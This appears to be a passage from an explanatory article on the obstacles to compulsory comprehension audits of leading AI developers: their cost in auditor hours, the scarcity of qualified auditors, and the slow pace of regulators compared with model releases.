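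Money is probably the smallest obstacle. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 comprehension audits would take about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from the company, excluding the auditors' initial training. At that rate, the 90 audits needed to be 99% sure of catching a 5% failure rate would take auditors about 4,100 hours, or a year's full-time work for two people. Pausing after a failed audit could cost a developer far more, especially if its rivals kept going. That is one reason Bodkin and colleagues would eventually make the audits compulsory for every leading company.

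Good auditors are scarce. They need much the same knowledge as the researchers they audit, and could often earn more by joining them. A few organisations also do much of the auditing. METR has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so losing a handful of its staff could weaken the oversight of two leading developers. Apprenticeships would produce more auditors, but only if agencies gave beginners some work that AI could do faster and accepted the delay.

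Speed may be the hardest constraint. The proposed trial would last three months, and a developer may release a new model in that time. The FSB took four months to finalize its draft guidance, and the EU's Article 14, adopted in 2024, will first apply more than three years later. An agency that starts training evaluators when it discovers a shortage will have to judge several generations of AI before those evaluators are ready. It can reduce that risk by training more evaluators than it currently needs, much as the weapons laboratories kept paying designers after the tests stopped.
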